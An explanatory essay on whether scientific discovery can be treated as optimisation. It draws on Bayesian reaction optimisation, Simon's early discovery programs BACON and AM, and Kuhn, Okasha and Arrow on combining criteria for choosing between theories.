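# Can scientific discovery be framed as optimising an objective, and what does that framing lose?

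## What it means to treat discovery as optimisation

In the widest sense, scientific discovery is successful scientific inquiry, including both the work and its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* lists things, events, causes, properties and theories among the objects of discovery. Optimisation is the much narrower task of finding the option with the highest score, given a set of options and a rule for scoring them. Since the 1970s, some philosophers and programmers have held that discovery is fundamentally a problem of this kind.

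In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) write, "Scientific discovery is fundamentally an optimization problem." In their account, theories and experiments are the options, and they are judged by quality, novelty and validity. Battleday and Gershman (2024) had already argued in *Artificial intelligence for science* that even the routine research most scientists spend their days on "is not simply optimization", because the hard part is formulating the problem.

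### The parts of an optimisation problem

*Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from the drug company Roche and the Swiss university EPFL tried to maximise a reaction's yield, the share of the starting material that ends up as the intended product. The reaction was a Suzuki coupling, a standard way of joining two carbon fragments. Chemists usually run it with palladium, but the team wanted to use nickel, which costs about 3,000 times less for the same number of atoms but is harder to work with.

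The chemists began with a candidate space, the set of all theories, experiments, proofs or designs that a search can consider. Their candidates were recipes, each combining one option from each of six lists: 50 ligands (molecules that attach to the metal and tune its behaviour), 4 nickel precatalysts (the compounds that supply the metal), 4 bases, 10 solvents, 3 co-solvents and 5 temperatures. That gives 50 × 4 × 4 × 10 × 3 × 5 = 120,000 recipes. Constraints then exclude candidates that nobody could or should try. Removing the recipes that called for a temperature above their solvent's boiling point left 88,000.

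An objective function is a rule that gives each candidate a number, with higher numbers for better candidates. For the chemist, that number is the yield. Sin and colleagues also scored selectivity, roughly how little by-product comes with the product, but yield is enough for now. Each of the 88,000 recipes has a yield, whether or not anybody ever runs it. An evaluator is the procedure, program or experiment that computes a candidate's score in practice. The Roche evaluator was a plate of 96 small vials, a robot to fill them, and an instrument that separates each mixture and measures the product's share of the total signal. Evaluators of this sort are slow and a little noisy, so running the same recipe twice gives slightly different yields.

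The remaining part is the search procedure, the method for choosing the next candidate from the scores so far. The team used Bayesian optimisation. A quasi-random rule first chose 96 recipes spread as widely as possible over the space. A program then fitted a statistical model to the 96 results and used it to predict a yield for each of the 88,000 recipes, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. A formula called the acquisition function used both figures to pick the next 96. It favoured recipes with high predicted yields and also recipes whose predictions were very uncertain, because a search that only refines the best recipe found so far can miss a better one in a distant part of the space. The robot ran the new plate, the program refitted the model, and the cycle repeated. A computer system that generates candidates, scores them and uses the scores to generate better ones is an automated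 search.

Before the program started, a chemist had designed two plates by hand, and the best recipe on them gave a yield of about 5 per cent. The program's first plate reached 51 per cent, and its last reached 76 per cent after the team had switched it from exploring to concentrating on its best leads. The whole campaign took 576 reactions, well under one per cent of the search space. This is only one reaction in one laboratory, though, and no score had guided the first plate, which sampled a good list of candidates evenly. Two thirds of the final yield was therefore reached before any optimising in the strict sense had begun.

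Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, a tutorial for laboratory scientists, give the general form. Let x be something an experimenter can do, chosen from a space X, and let M be the unknown mechanism by which nature responds, so that doing x produces the outcome o = M(x). A reward function r(x, o) records how much the experimenter values that outcome. The objective function is then

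f(x) = r(x, M(x)),

and the task is to find the x in X with the largest f(x). Each constraint adds a condition that some further function of x and M(x) must equal zero, or must not fall below it. The experimenter never sees f(x) itself, only y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise.

The notation separates M, which nature determines, from r, which people choose, whereas the word "score" conflates them. Measuring M cannot show whether people chose r well.

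### The same chemist asks why

Suppose the chemist now wants to know why the catalyst works. Sin and colleagues faced a similar question. They had expected the choice of ligand to matter most, as it usually does in such couplings, but when they analysed all 576 results, they found that one precatalyst mattered most and the ligands hardly mattered. So they reran their most promising recipes on a larger scale, with and without the added ligand. The results were essentially identical, and the team concluded that the precatalyst was catalysing the reaction by itself.

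The run without ligand left the yield unchanged, so it made no progress towards the search's objective of a higher yield. But that result showed the chemists which compound catalyses the reaction. The search deserves some credit for this, because its records led them to the right comparison. The comparison does not explain how the compound catalyses the reaction.

*Advancing Drug Discovery through Academia–Industry Collaborations* (2026) describes how chemists from the drug company MSD and a Princeton group added 721 different organic compounds, one at a time, to a nickel-catalysed coupling and measured the yield. They found that phthalimide, which nobody had expected to help, raised the yield, but they did not know why when they found it. Separate studies of the mechanism suggest that phthalimide stabilises a nickel complex midway through the reaction and keeps it from decomposing.

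Yu and colleagues distinguish knowing what hypotheses are plausible, knowing why an action had its outcome, and knowing how to act for the best result, and they build their formula for the last of these. Their evaluators are black boxes. In their example of antibody design, the evaluator takes in a protein sequence and returns an estimate of how strongly it binds, without explaining why. To cover research that aims only at explanation, they let the reward r be constant. But a constant reward makes every candidate equally good, so the objective function can no longer guide the choice of experiments. Researchers then have to choose them by some other quantity, such as how much information each is likely to yield. Whether such a quantity captures what the chemist meant by "why" is a separate question.

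### Discovery and justification

Philosophers were arguing about whether finding a theory could follow rules long before such programs existed. In 1840, William Whewell wrote that every discovery starts from a "happy thought" for which there is no recipe, though he also thought that rules could guide the work of developing and checking it. In the twentieth century this became a distinction between the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification".

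The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He observed that actual thinking is vague and jumpy, and that scientific geniuses have never felt bound to proceed in logical steps. He therefore argued that a theory of knowledge should leave the real thought process to psychologists and study a "rational reconstruction", a tidied-up substitute in which each step connects to the next. A mathematician's published proof comes close to what he had in mind. The proof belongs to the context of justification, while the way the mathematician found the theorem belongs to the context of discovery.

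Later writers have used the two phrases for several purposes. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, went back to the original passages and argued that Reichenbach's context of justification covers only the description of scientists' arguments, including their errors, and that he placed criticism of those arguments outside the distinction. In the simpler reading that is most common today, discovery means conceiving a theory, and justification means assessing the evidence for it.

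Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, separates having an idea from testing it. How someone arrives at a new theory or a musical theme may interest psychologists, but he argues that "there is no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". Logic applies only once someone has proposed the idea. The scientist then deduces predictions from the new theory and other accepted statements, preferring predictions that the current theory contradicts, and compares them with experiment. The new theory is false if a prediction fails, and survives for the time being if the predictions hold.

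In optimisation terms, Popper supplies an evaluator but refuses to supply a search procedure. Even the evaluator fits awkwardly, because its only verdicts are "failed" and "not failed yet", and the second is never final. On his account, a scientist who declares a theory finally verified has left the game. Popper's game therefore has no stopping point, whereas a search for the highest yield can stop when the yield reaches 100 per cent.

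The nickel campaign does not refute Popper. A program with no chemical intuition proposed recipes that the chemist had not tried, and some of them worked, but Popper's claim is about ideas that nobody has yet put forward. All 88,000 recipes were already implicit in six lists that chemists had written, so the program had to select from them but did not have to think of a ligand. According to *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* (2026), chemists draw up such lists from conditions that worked for similar reactions, from reasoning about mechanism and from intuition.

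A long enough list of candidates weakens this defence of Popper, because it blurs the difference between selecting a theory and conceiving one. A list of all English texts of under a thousand pages, for example, would include any theory that someone could write out in English at that length. A program that picked out the right text would only have "selected" it, yet it would be odd to deny that the program had discovered something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether there is a sharp line between choosing among known hypotheses and generating new ones. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued against Popper in 1973 that there can be rules for searching well for a hypothesis, because some ways of searching work better than others.

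### Four questions in one claim

The statement "discovery is optimisation" contains at least four claims, and a person can accept some and reject others without contradiction.

1. Does any objective exist whose maximum is what science seeks?
2. Can anyone write that objective down before knowing the answer?
3. Does following it lead to the goal?
4. Does reaching the maximum deliver everything that people wanted?

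The first question is whether a suitable objective function exists. An objective function gives each candidate a score, so it ranks all of them in a single order. Scientists want accuracy, explanatory power, robustness, novelty and low cost, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such goals may not fit any one stable ordering. If there are two theories where neither is better but they are not equally good, then no function of this kind can represent scientific merit. The nickel team faced a small version of this problem, since one recipe can give more product while another gives less by-product. They had their program keep track of the best trade-offs instead of a single winner.

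An objective might exist and still be of no use at the start of a project. Chemists knew what yield meant long before the nickel reaction worked, but a group that sets out to "discover a potent drug" may find, two years in, that it had the wrong idea of potency. Problem formulation means choosing, before any search begins, what to explain, which concepts to use, and what would count as success. Battleday and Gershman think this is the real difficulty of science. Zhang and colleagues agree that the criteria shift as research goes on, and they have their program revise its objectives along the way. The two groups are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, but they still disagree about whether revising the objectives is itself more optimisation.

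Even if the chemist has the right objective and knows it, a search that climbs towards higher scores can get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The two hand-designed plates show how easily a search can stay in a poor region. The chemist had the full results of the first plate before designing the second, and the best yield still stayed at about 5 per cent. Sin and colleagues point out that ligands, solvents and additives can create isolated peaks in the yield, so low scores in one region are little evidence of what lies in another. This is a problem with the search, and a better objective would not necessarily fix it.

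The last of the four concerns what the winner is worth. The number is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. In *Bayesian Optimization of a Suzuki Coupling for the Industrial Synthesis*, Molins, Fernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) wanted a more sustainable way to make an ingredient for blood-pressure drugs. They measured sustainability by process mass intensity, the mass of material used per kilogram of product. That is a sensible choice, but it counts a kilogram of water the same as a kilogram of toxic solvent. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

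Even a perfect measure of yield would leave something out if the chemist also wanted to understand why something is so. Chemists show that understanding by reasoning with it in new cases. Sin and colleagues then searched the same 88,000 recipes for a second nickel coupling. They started without earlier data and had yields above 95 per cent within three plates. This time the choice of ligand mattered a good deal.

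## Simon's argument that a search needs only a test for success

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Socrates answers with a story in which the soul learned everything in earlier lives, so that discovering something means remembering it. The puzzle matters to anyone who thinks of discovery as a search, because searching for something seems to require a description of it.

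Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, turned the puzzle into a dilemma, quoted in Bradie's *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974). He said that "to search for the solution of a problem is an absurdity", because people who know what they are looking for have no problem, and people who do not know cannot expect to find anything. Since scientists do search and find, Polanyi concluded that they know more than they can put into words, and he called this tacit knowledge. He thought that a scientist who sees a good problem already senses some hidden order behind it, and then works towards it by "feelings of a deepening coherence". According to Simpson's *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno* (2026), Polanyi first gave this answer in lectures in 1962, and later said he had needed three years to become confident that it was right.

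Bradie replied that the dilemma can be refuted without appealing to tacit knowledge, and Herbert Simon thought so too. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Simon and his long-time collaborator Allen Newell quoted Meno's question and answered that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test.

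The search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is an example. The conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so a counterexample would be an even number above 2 that is not. The test for 28 is to subtract each prime up to 14 and check whether the difference is prime. 28 − 2 = 26 and 28 − 3 = 25 are not prime, but 28 − 5 = 23 is, so 28 is not a counterexample. If none of the differences had been prime, it would have been one. Anybody who can recognise a prime can carry out this test without knowing whether a counterexample exists. The generator produces the even numbers 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on.

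Polanyi's dilemma therefore depends on confusing two meanings of "know what you are looking for". The searcher knows which condition the number must meet but not which number meets it, and nothing in that condition is tacit.

### From a test to a score

A test for success does not provide a good way to generate candidates. Newell and Simon's example is chess, where checkmate is easy to recognise but no player, human or machine, had a procedure that generated only winning moves. Players instead generate several moves and judge them by rough and often wrong estimates of how promising the resulting positions are.

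Such a measure is a test with degrees, and so is an objective function. A pass-or-fail test is the special case in which every candidate scores either 0 or 1. Setting a threshold, such as a yield of at least 70 per cent, turns any objective function into a pass-or-fail test. The degrees matter because a pass-or-fail test scores all failures the same. With that threshold, the Roche chemists' recipes at 5 and 51 per cent would both have failed, and the program would have had no basis for searching near one rather than the other.

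Degrees help only if they carry information about where the solutions are. Newell and Simon point out that if solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no search method can be more intelligent than any other, though one searcher may be luckier. They give three conditions for doing better than luck: the candidates must show some pattern, the searcher must be able to detect it, and the generator must adjust to what the searcher detects.

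A score that doesn't help a search is easy to invent. For Goldbach's conjecture, one could count the ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes and prefer low counts, since a counterexample would have a count of zero. But the counts tend to grow with the numbers, so a search that followed this score would settle on 4, 6, 8 and 12, which each have a count of one and are not counterexamples.

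A score also cannot usually show that a candidate is the best one. The nickel campaign's 76 per cent does not rule out a recipe with 80. Simon thought that people mostly do not look for the best anyway. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) he traces this idea to a 1935 student project on public recreation in Milwaukee, where officials had to divide money between maintaining playgrounds and paying the staff who led activities there. According to economic theory, they should have divided it so that the next dollar would bring the same return on either side. Simon saw nobody doing this, and he could not see how anybody could, because there was no way to weigh a tidier playground against better leadership. Instead, officials wanted more money for whichever of the two they were responsible for.

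Simon later concluded that people who do not know how to optimise can often "satisfice", or find something good enough. His claim is therefore weaker than the slogan that discovery is optimisation. It requires a test that some candidates pass, and perhaps a rough sense of better and worse along the way, but not a function that science is trying to maximise.

### Can discovery have a logic?

In *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?*, Simon (1973) replied to Popper that a logic of discovery needs only to contain norms for searching, not to guarantee discoveries. These norms make sense relative to a goal. If the goal is to find the pattern in some data, we can explain why a procedure that finds it in fewer steps is better.

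Two procedures could each find the pattern in the letters A B A C A D A E. One tries every possible rule for producing letters, in order of length. The other first checks whether any letter recurs at regular intervals. It finds an A in every other place, sets the As aside, and finds that the remaining letters run through the alphabet. The second is much faster, but neither requires genius. Simon distinguished finding a pattern from the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the pattern to continue. A person can find the pattern in these eight letters without knowing whether the next two will be A and F.

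In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) describe three general search methods. Generate-and-test produces candidates and checks each one. Heuristic search creates new candidates by modifying earlier ones, using information from those earlier candidates to choose each modification. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps but is not guaranteed to. Means-ends analysis is a form of heuristic search that compares the current candidate with the goal, picks a difference between them and applies an operation known to reduce that kind of difference.

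School algebra shows how much searching this can avoid. To solve 3x + 2 = x + 10, one could substitute numbers until one fits. Means-ends analysis instead compares the equation with the form that a solution must have, "x = a number", and removes the differences. Subtracting x from both sides removes the x on the right, and subtracting 2 from both sides removes the 2 on the left. That leaves 2x = 8, and dividing by 2 gives x = 4. Newell and Simon use an equation of this type to illustrate how part of the test has moved into the generator. Every step preserves the solution, so the method avoids most of the wrong answers that guessing would produce and then have to reject.

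Simon and colleagues call such methods weak, because they work almost anywhere and assume little about the subject. Experts use strong methods tailored to what their field already knows, and often hardly need to search. The researchers find it ironic that routine science therefore looks like expert problem solving, while revolutionary science looks like the work of novices, full of trial and error. This is because nobody has strong methods for new problems yet. It also follows that discovery needs no special theory. Simon even said that "insight" is just another word for the familiar process of recognising something.

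### BACON and Kepler's third law

The main evidence in the 1981 paper came from BACON.4, the latest in a series of programs that Pat Langley had started and named after Francis Bacon. It looks for laws in tables of measurements. Three of its rules are enough to find Kepler's third law of planetary motion:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, record that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
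- If one quantity rises as another falls, compute their product.

Let D be a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P the time it takes to orbit the Sun, in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

Neither D nor P is constant, but they rise together, so the program computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P². This has the same value for all three planets, apart from rounding error, and the program records it as a law. Simon and colleagues ran the same steps on six planets, using figures that Kepler "might have" gathered.

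BACON is the most famous example of discovery as search, but it is not a good example of discovery as optimisation. It tests whether a column is constant and never gives a formula a score, so it has no objective function. If it did score formulas, a natural score would be the largest value in the column divided by the smallest, with 1 as the ideal. D alone scores 5.20 and D/P scores 2.28, which is a clear improvement. But D²/P also scores 2.28, and is very slightly worse on the unrounded figures. A program that multiplied or divided by D or P one step at a time, and kept only improvements, would stop at D/P and never reach the law. BACON's rules get past this point because they use the direction of each trend, which the score does not record.

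The program could use the laws it found to build further laws. In experiments on a gas, it first held the amount and the temperature fixed and found that pressure times volume was constant. It then treated that constant as a new measurement, varied the temperature, and found that the two were proportional. Finally, it varied the amount and found the ideal gas law.

The program could also introduce quantities that nobody had measured. In one run, the data were the accelerations of pairs of blocks joined by a spring. The ratio of the accelerations was 1.20 for blocks A and B, and 0.80 for A and C. The program assigned these numbers to B and C as properties. When it then paired B with C, the ratio was 0.667, which is 0.80 divided by 1.20. Physicists call this property inertial mass, measured here with A as the unit.

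Simon and colleagues list a dozen or so laws that BACON.4 found in this way, including Ohm's law for electric currents and Snell's law for the bending of light. They acknowledge that it could ignore a little noise but not serious irregularities, and that it could not retract a generalisation that went too far. It ran no real experiments and invented no instruments. It also found only what scientists already knew, and for this reason Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, denies that the programs from Simon's group were discovery machines.

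Alai's objection counts against any claim that BACON added to science. It is weaker against Simon's argument that a few general rules are enough to get from the data to the law, because an old law can show this as well as a new one. The harder question is whether the programmers unknowingly built in the answer, for instance by supplying just the right concepts. Simon and his colleagues concede that they know of no formal way to settle this, and say only that they looked for tailor-made assumptions and found few.

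### The Automated Mathematician

Unlike BACON, which stops when it finds a constant, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, or AM, had no such stopping point. *AM*, Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis (1976), describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics for developing them. Its only objective was to maximise how interesting its activities were. It had no list of theorems to find, and it could "never succeed or fail in any absolute sense". AM therefore comes closest, of the early programs, to discovery as optimisation.

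AM gave every concept a number for its worth, found by adding up the numbers for each reason in its favour. A concept gained worth if it was connected to other worthwhile concepts, if examples of it could be found but not too easily, or if it led to strong conjectures. AM also gave every possible task, such as "find examples of set union", a priority based on the reasons for doing it. It took the task with the highest priority, worked on it until the time or memory allowed for it ran out, and then took the next.

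One of AM's early tasks was to find examples of equal sets. Very few of the pairs it tried were equal, and one of its heuristics was to loosen a concept that so few things satisfy. Loosening equality gave it "has the same length as", from which it built the natural numbers. It arrived at multiplication by four separate routes, so it rated multiplication more highly. Reversing multiplication gave it the divisors of a number. Another heuristic was to look at the extreme cases of any interesting function, which led it to the primes, the numbers with the fewest divisors. After about an hour of computing, AM had also conjectured, with no means of proof, that every number breaks down into primes in only one way and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

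AM's search led to one idea that Lenat had not foreseen, numbers with unusually many divisors for their size. The idea seemed new until it emerged that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these numbers decades earlier.

These results do not show that the score made AM successful. Lenat varied parts of the program and found that it still worked after many kinds of "de-tuning", whereas a few key starting concepts, including equality, made an enormous difference. Performance also declined as AM moved further from its starting concepts. Lenat's explanation was that heuristics are mostly "compiled hindsight". People learn which questions about numbers are fruitful by studying numbers for a long time. AM had done no such study of the concepts it had just invented, so it had to rate them in advance using rules made for something else.

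Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna objected in 1984 that some of AM's published rules relied on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar", so its discoveries might have depended largely on procedures that Lenat never described. One rule also raised the priority of any concept the user had recently mentioned, so the user could have influenced what AM found. Lenat wrote in his thesis that AM made the discoveries he reported by itself, with a person only watching. That answers the concern about the user but not the one about the undefined phrases.

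Lenat designed his next system, described in *EURISKO*, to discover new heuristics in the way that AM had discovered concepts. This proved much harder than he had expected, and the difficulty changed his view of AM. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, put much more weight on how AM represented its concepts. Each concept was a short program in the language Lisp, and AM made new concepts by altering old ones. For example, a Lisp program for testing whether two lists are equal checks that each pair of items matches and that the lists end together. If the check on the items is deleted, the program tests whether the lists have the same length. This tiny change, made without regard to meaning, turns one important mathematical idea into another. Lisp is close enough to elementary mathematics for this to happen often. Heuristics are longer and messier when written as programs,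 and small changes to them mostly produce nonsense.

If this is right, much of AM's power came from its generator, which produced so many good candidates that choosing among them was easy. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, draws the related lesson that a discovery program needs a close fit between the form of its expressions and their meaning. It is still hard to say how much each factor contributed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its behaviour but a methodological failure for the field, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to separate the causes of its success.

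### What has to come before the search

Simon's argument shows that anyone with a test for success and a way of generating candidates can search. This defeats the paradox as Polanyi stated it, but it does not show that scientists usually have the test before they begin. Simpson separates two questions in Meno's speech, how to begin an inquiry and how to recognise what one is looking for, and the test answers the second. To begin, a searcher also needs a way of representing the starting point, the goal and everything in between, which Newell and Simon call a problem space. In 1976 they said that how people or programs construct one for a new situation was still an open research question.

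Polanyi could also reply that a person can have a test without being able to state it. A mathematician, for example, may recognise the right proof but be unable to say what makes it right. Simon's argument is compatible with this, since a searcher with a tacit test can still generate candidates and stop at one that passes. But a program cannot apply the test until someone has written it down. Langley wrote the test for BACON and Lenat wrote the score for AM, so neither program is evidence about searches that begin without a written test or score.

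Simon and colleagues admit that the goals of science are often indefinite. When John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier searched for the planet now called Neptune, they knew it had to explain the irregularities in the orbits of known planets. Darwin was looking only for a way to bring order to the data on living things and fossils. Simon and colleagues suggest that large, vague problems break down into smaller ones that ordinary problem solving can handle. That may well be true, but someone still has to decide what the smaller problems are. They ask how anyone would have defined "the problem of combustion" just before Lavoisier. A chemist of that time could have given BACON a table of weights before and after burning, but only after deciding that a good account of burning had to get the weights right.

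## Whether several scientific criteria can be combined into one ranking

Chemists in Lavoisier's time could want a theory of burning to account for the weights of the substances involved and also to explain why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. Lavoisier's oxygen theory accounted for the weights, while the older phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, explained the resemblance. A chemist who cared about both had to decide which theory was better overall. An objective function requires such a decision for every pair of candidates.

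### When a ranking can become a score

An existing ranking of finitely many candidates can always be turned into numerical scores if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two candidates, either one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Each candidate's score can then be the number of candidates, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If A is best, B and C tie, and D is worst, the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1.

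Only the order of these numbers is meaningful. Scores of 100, 7, 7 and 2 would represent the same ranking equally well, so we cannot conclude from the original scores that the step from C down to D is twice the step from A down to B.

With infinitely many candidates, it may be impossible to represent a complete and transitive ranking with numerical scores. For example, a scientist might always prefer the more accurate theory and use simplicity only to break ties, where accuracy and simplicity can each have any value from 0 to 1. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no assignment of numbers represents this kind of strict priority. Among theories with an accuracy of exactly 0.5, the simplest must score higher than the least simple, so their scores mark out an interval on the number line. Every other level of accuracy needs its own interval, and no two intervals can overlap. Each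 interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of accuracy. This is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

The difficulty disappears if the scientist records accuracy to two decimal places. The score can then be 1,000 times the accuracy plus the simplicity, because the smallest difference in accuracy adds 10 points and simplicity adds at most 1. Debreu's result rarely matters to someone running a program, although it does limit what a score can represent in principle.

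A more practical problem is that some pairs of theories cannot be compared on a given criterion. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) considers measuring scope by a theory's consequences, so that one theory has at least as much scope as another if it implies everything the other does. Two theories are then incomparable in scope if each implies something the other does not. A numerical score cannot represent this, because it must either rank one theory above the other or make them tie.

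The two theories are incomparable in scope, not tied. If they were tied, adding one new consequence to the first would make it the better one. But the enlarged theory still would not imply everything that the second does, so the two would remain incomparable. Okasha treats completeness as a reasonable idealisation because he thinks scope is the only common criterion with this problem. That is plausible for a few close rivals, but much less plausible for a candidate space containing every theory that a search could consider.

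### An objective for any outcome

Even where a score exists, that may mean very little, because a score can be constructed to fit any choice. Chemists eventually accepted the oxygen theory, and their choice maximised an objective function that gives that theory 1 and every other theory of burning 0. If they had kept phlogiston instead, or chosen by tossing a coin, a function that gives the chosen theory 1 and the rest 0 would have fitted just as well.

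The bare claim that science maximises some objective is therefore empty, because it is true whatever scientists do. Nobody could have written down the function for the oxygen theory without first knowing which theory would win. The function's having only the scores 1 and 0 is not the problem, since the test for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture also has only those two results.

The claim is informative about science only if it specifies a rule that people could apply to theories they have not yet judged. The natural way to build such a rule is from the qualities scientists look for in a theory.

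### Kuhn's five criteria

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1972), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five such qualities, without claiming that the list is complete:

- Accuracy: the theory's consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
- Scope: its consequences extend well beyond what its inventor set out to explain.
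- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena or to relationships they had not noticed.

Astronomers who compared Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun there, found that accuracy, consistency and simplicity did not all favour the same system. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary central Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on the measure used. Calculating a planet's position took about as much labour in either system, but to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions, such as their occasional backward loops, Copernicus needed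 one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two.

Kuhn saw two difficulties here: each criterion is imprecise, and the criteria conflict. Okasha points out that removing the imprecision creates more conflict. Splitting simplicity into "little labour" and "few circles", for example, makes each part clear but adds another criterion to weigh against the rest.

Kuhn held that two scientists can agree on the criteria and the evidence and still rationally choose different theories, because they weigh the criteria differently. Okasha quotes his best-known formulation, from the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice". Kuhn meant that many rules for combining the criteria would be acceptable, and that nothing singles out one of them as correct.

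### Arrow's theorem, with theories in place of candidates

Okasha asked whether there is even one acceptable rule. He used a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow studied rules that take in every voter's ranking of some options and return one ranking for the whole society. Okasha replaced the voters with criteria and the options with theories. His rule takes in a ranking by accuracy, a ranking by simplicity and so on, and returns an overall ranking of the theories. Arrow's four conditions then become:

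- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns an overall ranking however the theories rank on each criterion.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory is better than another on every criterion, it is better overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always prevails. That is, there is no criterion such that a theory that is better on it is always better overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on how any other theory ranks.

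Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three options. For example, deciding each pair by a majority of the criteria may not produce a ranking. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C by accuracy; B, C, A by simplicity; and C, A, B by scope. Then A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. No numerical scores can represent this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

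If the conditions are reasonable for theories, there are no acceptable rules, so Kuhn was wrong to think there are too many. Okasha considered this more worrying than Kuhn's conclusion. A scientist faced with many acceptable rules can pick one or accept that colleagues may reasonably pick others, but neither option helps if no rule is acceptable.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, where choosing the one favoured by most criteria works well, and Kuhn's own examples mostly involve two. But scientists often have to choose among three or more. For example, if two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

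Another option is to drop the condition against dictatorship and give accuracy strict priority, with the other criteria only breaking ties. Some empiricists might welcome this, but Okasha objects that real measurements contain errors. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, errors included, and still predict the next measurement less accurately than a smooth curve that misses some of the points. Scientists would also have to decide which criterion to use next whenever two theories were equally accurate.

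### How a hopeless theory can change the winner

A Borda count always gives a ranking, by adding up the points each theory gets across the criteria. With three theories, a theory gets 2 points for each criterion on which it is best, 1 for each on which it is second and 0 for each on which it is last. Suppose the order is A, B, C on three criteria and B, C, A on the other two.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
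| Three criteria with the order A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two criteria with the order B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B beats A by 7 points to 6. Leaving out C reverses this result, even though C is worse than B on every criterion and so nobody has a reason to choose it. With only two theories left, the better one on each criterion gets 1 point and the other gets none, so A beats B by 3 to 2.

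The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow's condition, strictly, compares two cases with the same options, rather than cases with and without one of them. The Borda count fails this version too. If C stays but ranks below A on the last two criteria, the order there becomes B, A, C. A now has 8 points and B still has 7. The winner has changed, even though A and B compare as they did before on all five criteria.

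This is a serious flaw in a score that is supposed to guide a search. A theory's Borda score depends on which other theories are on the list, whereas a chemical recipe's yield is the same whatever it is compared with. A search that has found only A and B ranks A first. When it finds C, it ranks B first, although C is worse than B on every criterion. This can happen in practice, because some research software combines its objectives by Borda count.

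The Borda count has some merit, though, because it uses the number of places between two theories as a rough measure of how far apart they are. On the two criteria where B beats A, C ranks between them, so B's lead there may be large. On the other three, A is only one place ahead of B. But the number of places is a poor measure of distance, because it depends on which other theories people have thought of. Measuring the distance directly would be better.

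### Richer information

The economist Amartya Sen developed this idea for voting. Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they can't take into account how much better one option is than another for any person, or whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. When Sen let the rules use numbers instead, he found that the impossibility disappears only if some comparison between people is also possible. Knowing the size of the differences for each person separately does not help.

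For theories, this means that the criteria must be comparable in some way. Okasha gives the example of a theory with 10 per cent less scope than its rival but 15 per cent more accuracy. Percentages like these make sense if each criterion has a true zero, as length does, even if the units differ. Such comparisons are enough to escape Arrow's result if no score is negative.

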